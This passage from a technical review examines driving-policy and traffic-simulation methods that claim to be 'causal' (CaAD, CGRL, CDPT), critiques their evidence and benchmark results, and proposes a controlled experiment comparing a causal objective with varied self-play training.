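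Neither stage involves an intervention on traffic. The joint prediction learns which responses accompany which ego paths in the recordings. Suppose experts merge mainly when the driver alongside is already slowing down, and that driver makes room in 95 of 100 recorded merges. If a policy merged regardless of whether that driver was slowing down, perhaps only 60 of 100 would make room. A model trained with CaAD's objective would still learn the 95% rate. In the second stage, every ego path in a group is paired with the same predicted paths of other road users, so the predicted road users don't react to differences between the ego paths. "Causal" here refers to the structural assumption that the futures of the ego vehicle and the relevant road users are linked.

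On Bench2Drive, CaAD succeeded on 158 of the 220 routes (71.81%), compared with 147 for HiP-AD when Moon and colleagues retrained it. CaAD's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for offences, was 87.53, only 1.15 points above HiP-AD's 86.38. Moon and colleagues report a single result for each system, so the difference of 11 routes could partly be chance.

They tested the components on 54 of the routes, after shorter training. The table converts their success rates into numbers of routes.

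| Version | Driving score | Successful routes, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 83.12 | 34 |
| HiP-AD with reinforcement learning | 87.43 | 35 |
| Joint prediction, without selecting the future by the ego path | 84.76 | 35 |
| Joint prediction, selecting the future by the ego path | 88.61 | 41 |
| Full CaAD | 91.05 | 43 |

CaAD uses joint prediction only during training, so its success does not obviously come from a larger network at driving time. The model in the third row also trains on joint prediction but hardly improves on HiP-AD, so the extra training task alone does not explain the gain. The way CaAD organises the predictions seems to matter.

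The size of the effect is less certain. Full CaAD succeeded on nine more of the 54 routes than HiP-AD. At that rate, it would have succeeded on about 37 more of all 220 routes, but it succeeded on 11 more. Part of the advantage may have come from the shorter training, if joint prediction helps a network learn faster.

The Bench2Drive traffic resembled the training traffic, as in Huang and colleagues' test, so it did not show how CaAD handles unfamiliar traffic. CaAD also scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a test based on real recordings, against 90.8 for the next best system. But NAVSIM uses log replay, and CaAD's reinforcement learning there used NAVSIM's own score as its reward. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that CaAD can perform worse when a scene involves conventions that are rare in its training data. They found no case in which it reliably made way for an emergency vehicle.

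### Selecting "causal" features at a junction

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Inspired Multi-Agent Decision-Making via Graph Reinforcement Learning*, use the language of intervention more directly. Their policy, CGRL, must turn or go straight at a simulated junction without traffic lights, among 15 cars that follow IDM. It receives a graph in which each vehicle is a node and nearby vehicles are connected. One network compresses the graph into a short list of features, and training divides these into causal features Z_c and spurious features Z_s. The driving policy receives only the causal features.

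The division depends on mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training makes I(Z_c; Z_s) small, so that the two groups of features overlap little, and makes I(Z_c; A* | Z_s) large, where A* is the best action. The second quantity measures how much the causal features reveal about the best action when the spurious ones are already known. Wang and colleagues treat it as the effect of an intervention:

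I(Z_c → A* | do(Z_s)) = I(Z_c; A* | Z_s)

The left-hand side refers to setting the spurious features from outside, but the method only calculates the right-hand side, from ordinary driving data. The two sides are equal only under strong assumptions, such as that no hidden factor influences both Z_c and the action. The method calls features causal if they are informative, so the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example would probably qualify, because it reveals a great deal about whether the driver is braking.

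The published causal graph also conflicts with the method, presumably because an arrow is missing. It has an arrow from the spurious features, Z_s, to the best action, A*, but none from the causal features, Z_c. With this graph, Z_c would add no information about A* once Z_s was known, so the quantity that training is supposed to maximise would be zero.

CGRL reduced collisions. The most similar system in the comparison, GCN-GAT-D3QN, uses the same types of graph layers and the same learning algorithm but has no causal filter. The collision rates in 2,000 test drives were as follows.

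| Manoeuvre | GCN-GAT-D3QN | CGRL |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 20.15% | 13.50% |
| Straight on | 14.45% | 11.35% |
| Right turn | 10.25% | 7.00% |

The average speeds were almost the same, so CGRL did not improve simply by driving more slowly. But it had an additional network that learned to reconstruct the connections between vehicles. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that kept this network and dropped the causal terms, so the improvement could come from better compression of the scene.

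The CGRL paper does not test generalisation. The other cars started in random places, but the paper gives only one set of IDM constants and one junction layout. Reducing the other cars' headway from 1.5 seconds to 0.8 only during testing would have been a simple way to check whether CGRL depended on one style of driving.

### Carrying driving patterns from one dataset to another

The third attempt does test on another dataset, but it trains a traffic model rather than a driving policy. In Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Causal Driving Patterns for Generalizable Traffic Simulation with Diffusion-Based Distillation*, the method is called CDPT. It starts from a diffusion model trained on Waymo recordings. This teacher model then trains a student model through distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce aspects of the teacher:

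- its internal description of a scene
- the probabilities it gives to different actions
- the features that distinguish one scene from another.

In a second phase, the teacher generates artificial scenes that resemble a few samples from INTERACTION, a dataset with many merges, roundabouts and busy junctions. The student continues training on these scenes.

Chen and colleagues say the student learns causal driving patterns, such as a pedestrian's movement causing a car to brake. But none of the three training objectives involves altering a pedestrian and checking whether the car still brakes, so "causal" describes what the designers hope distillation will transfer. If the teacher had learned to associate braking with something that merely accompanies pedestrians, the student would learn that too.

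The transfer results are nevertheless good. In 498 INTERACTION scenes, CDPT reduced the collision rate from the teacher's 12.4% to 6.9% and the off-road rate from 7.1% to 3.1%. In 914 Waymo scenes, the collision rate fell from 10.4% to 7.6%, so adapting to the new data did not make the model worse on the old. However, the teacher had never seen INTERACTION's recordings, while the full method had already used a few of them. Chen and colleagues do not report how the teacher performs after ordinary further training on the same samples, so the improvement cannot yet be credited to the supposedly causal patterns.

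These numbers measure how well the simulated traffic behaves around an ego vehicle that repeats its recorded movements, not whether a policy generalises. CDPT could still help indirectly, because traffic that resembles several places would be a better training environment than traffic that resembles one.

### Would more varied training do as well?

The alternative is to train a large network among many kinds of drivers, without a causal objective. GigaFlow did well on three benchmarks without a causal module, and uncertainty-driven self-play is meant to widen the range of behaviour further. In forecasting models, using more data reduced the response to irrelevant road users more than deleting those road users during training did.

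Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with this approach. They suggest that training in many environments encourages an agent to learn a causal model, because it can't do well in all of them without one. They also cite a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. If a self-play policy were robust to a wide enough range of drivers, the extended theorem would imply that it had also learned a causal model.

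Self-play also has an advantage over recordings because the policy can try actions that a human driver would not have taken and observe how others respond, which makes its actions a kind of intervention. But only its training partners respond, so it learns nothing about drivers with a different convention, as in the narrow street. A causal objective cannot supply that experience either, so both approaches need varied partners. The remaining disagreement is over whether a causal objective lets a policy learn more from the same partners.

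An experiment could settle this by training four groups of policies, two with the causal objective and two without. In each pair, one group would train among similar drivers and the other among varied drivers. All four would need the same network size, number of training steps and computing budget. The policies without the causal objective should have a substitute task that takes as much computation, such as predicting randomly chosen road users instead of the relevant ones. The test would change only the other drivers, using driver models not used in training.

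A policy generalises better if its success rate falls less when the other drivers are unfamiliar. Suppose an ordinary policy completes 90% of its drives successfully among familiar drivers and 70% among unfamiliar ones. A causal policy that scored 95% and 75% would drive better in both settings, but it would lose the same 20 points. One that scored 90% and 82% would generalise better, because it would lose only 8.

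Such a test would have to be larger than Bench2Drive. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 75% would require about 1,250 independent drives per policy, though fewer might be enough if both policies faced identical scenes. Each policy would also need several training runs, because two copies of the same network can learn to rely on different road users.

Repeating the experiment with larger networks and more kinds of partners would test whether scale and variety alone can eliminate the causal policy's advantage. Even if they can, the causal objective might be worth using if it achieves the same robustness with less training.
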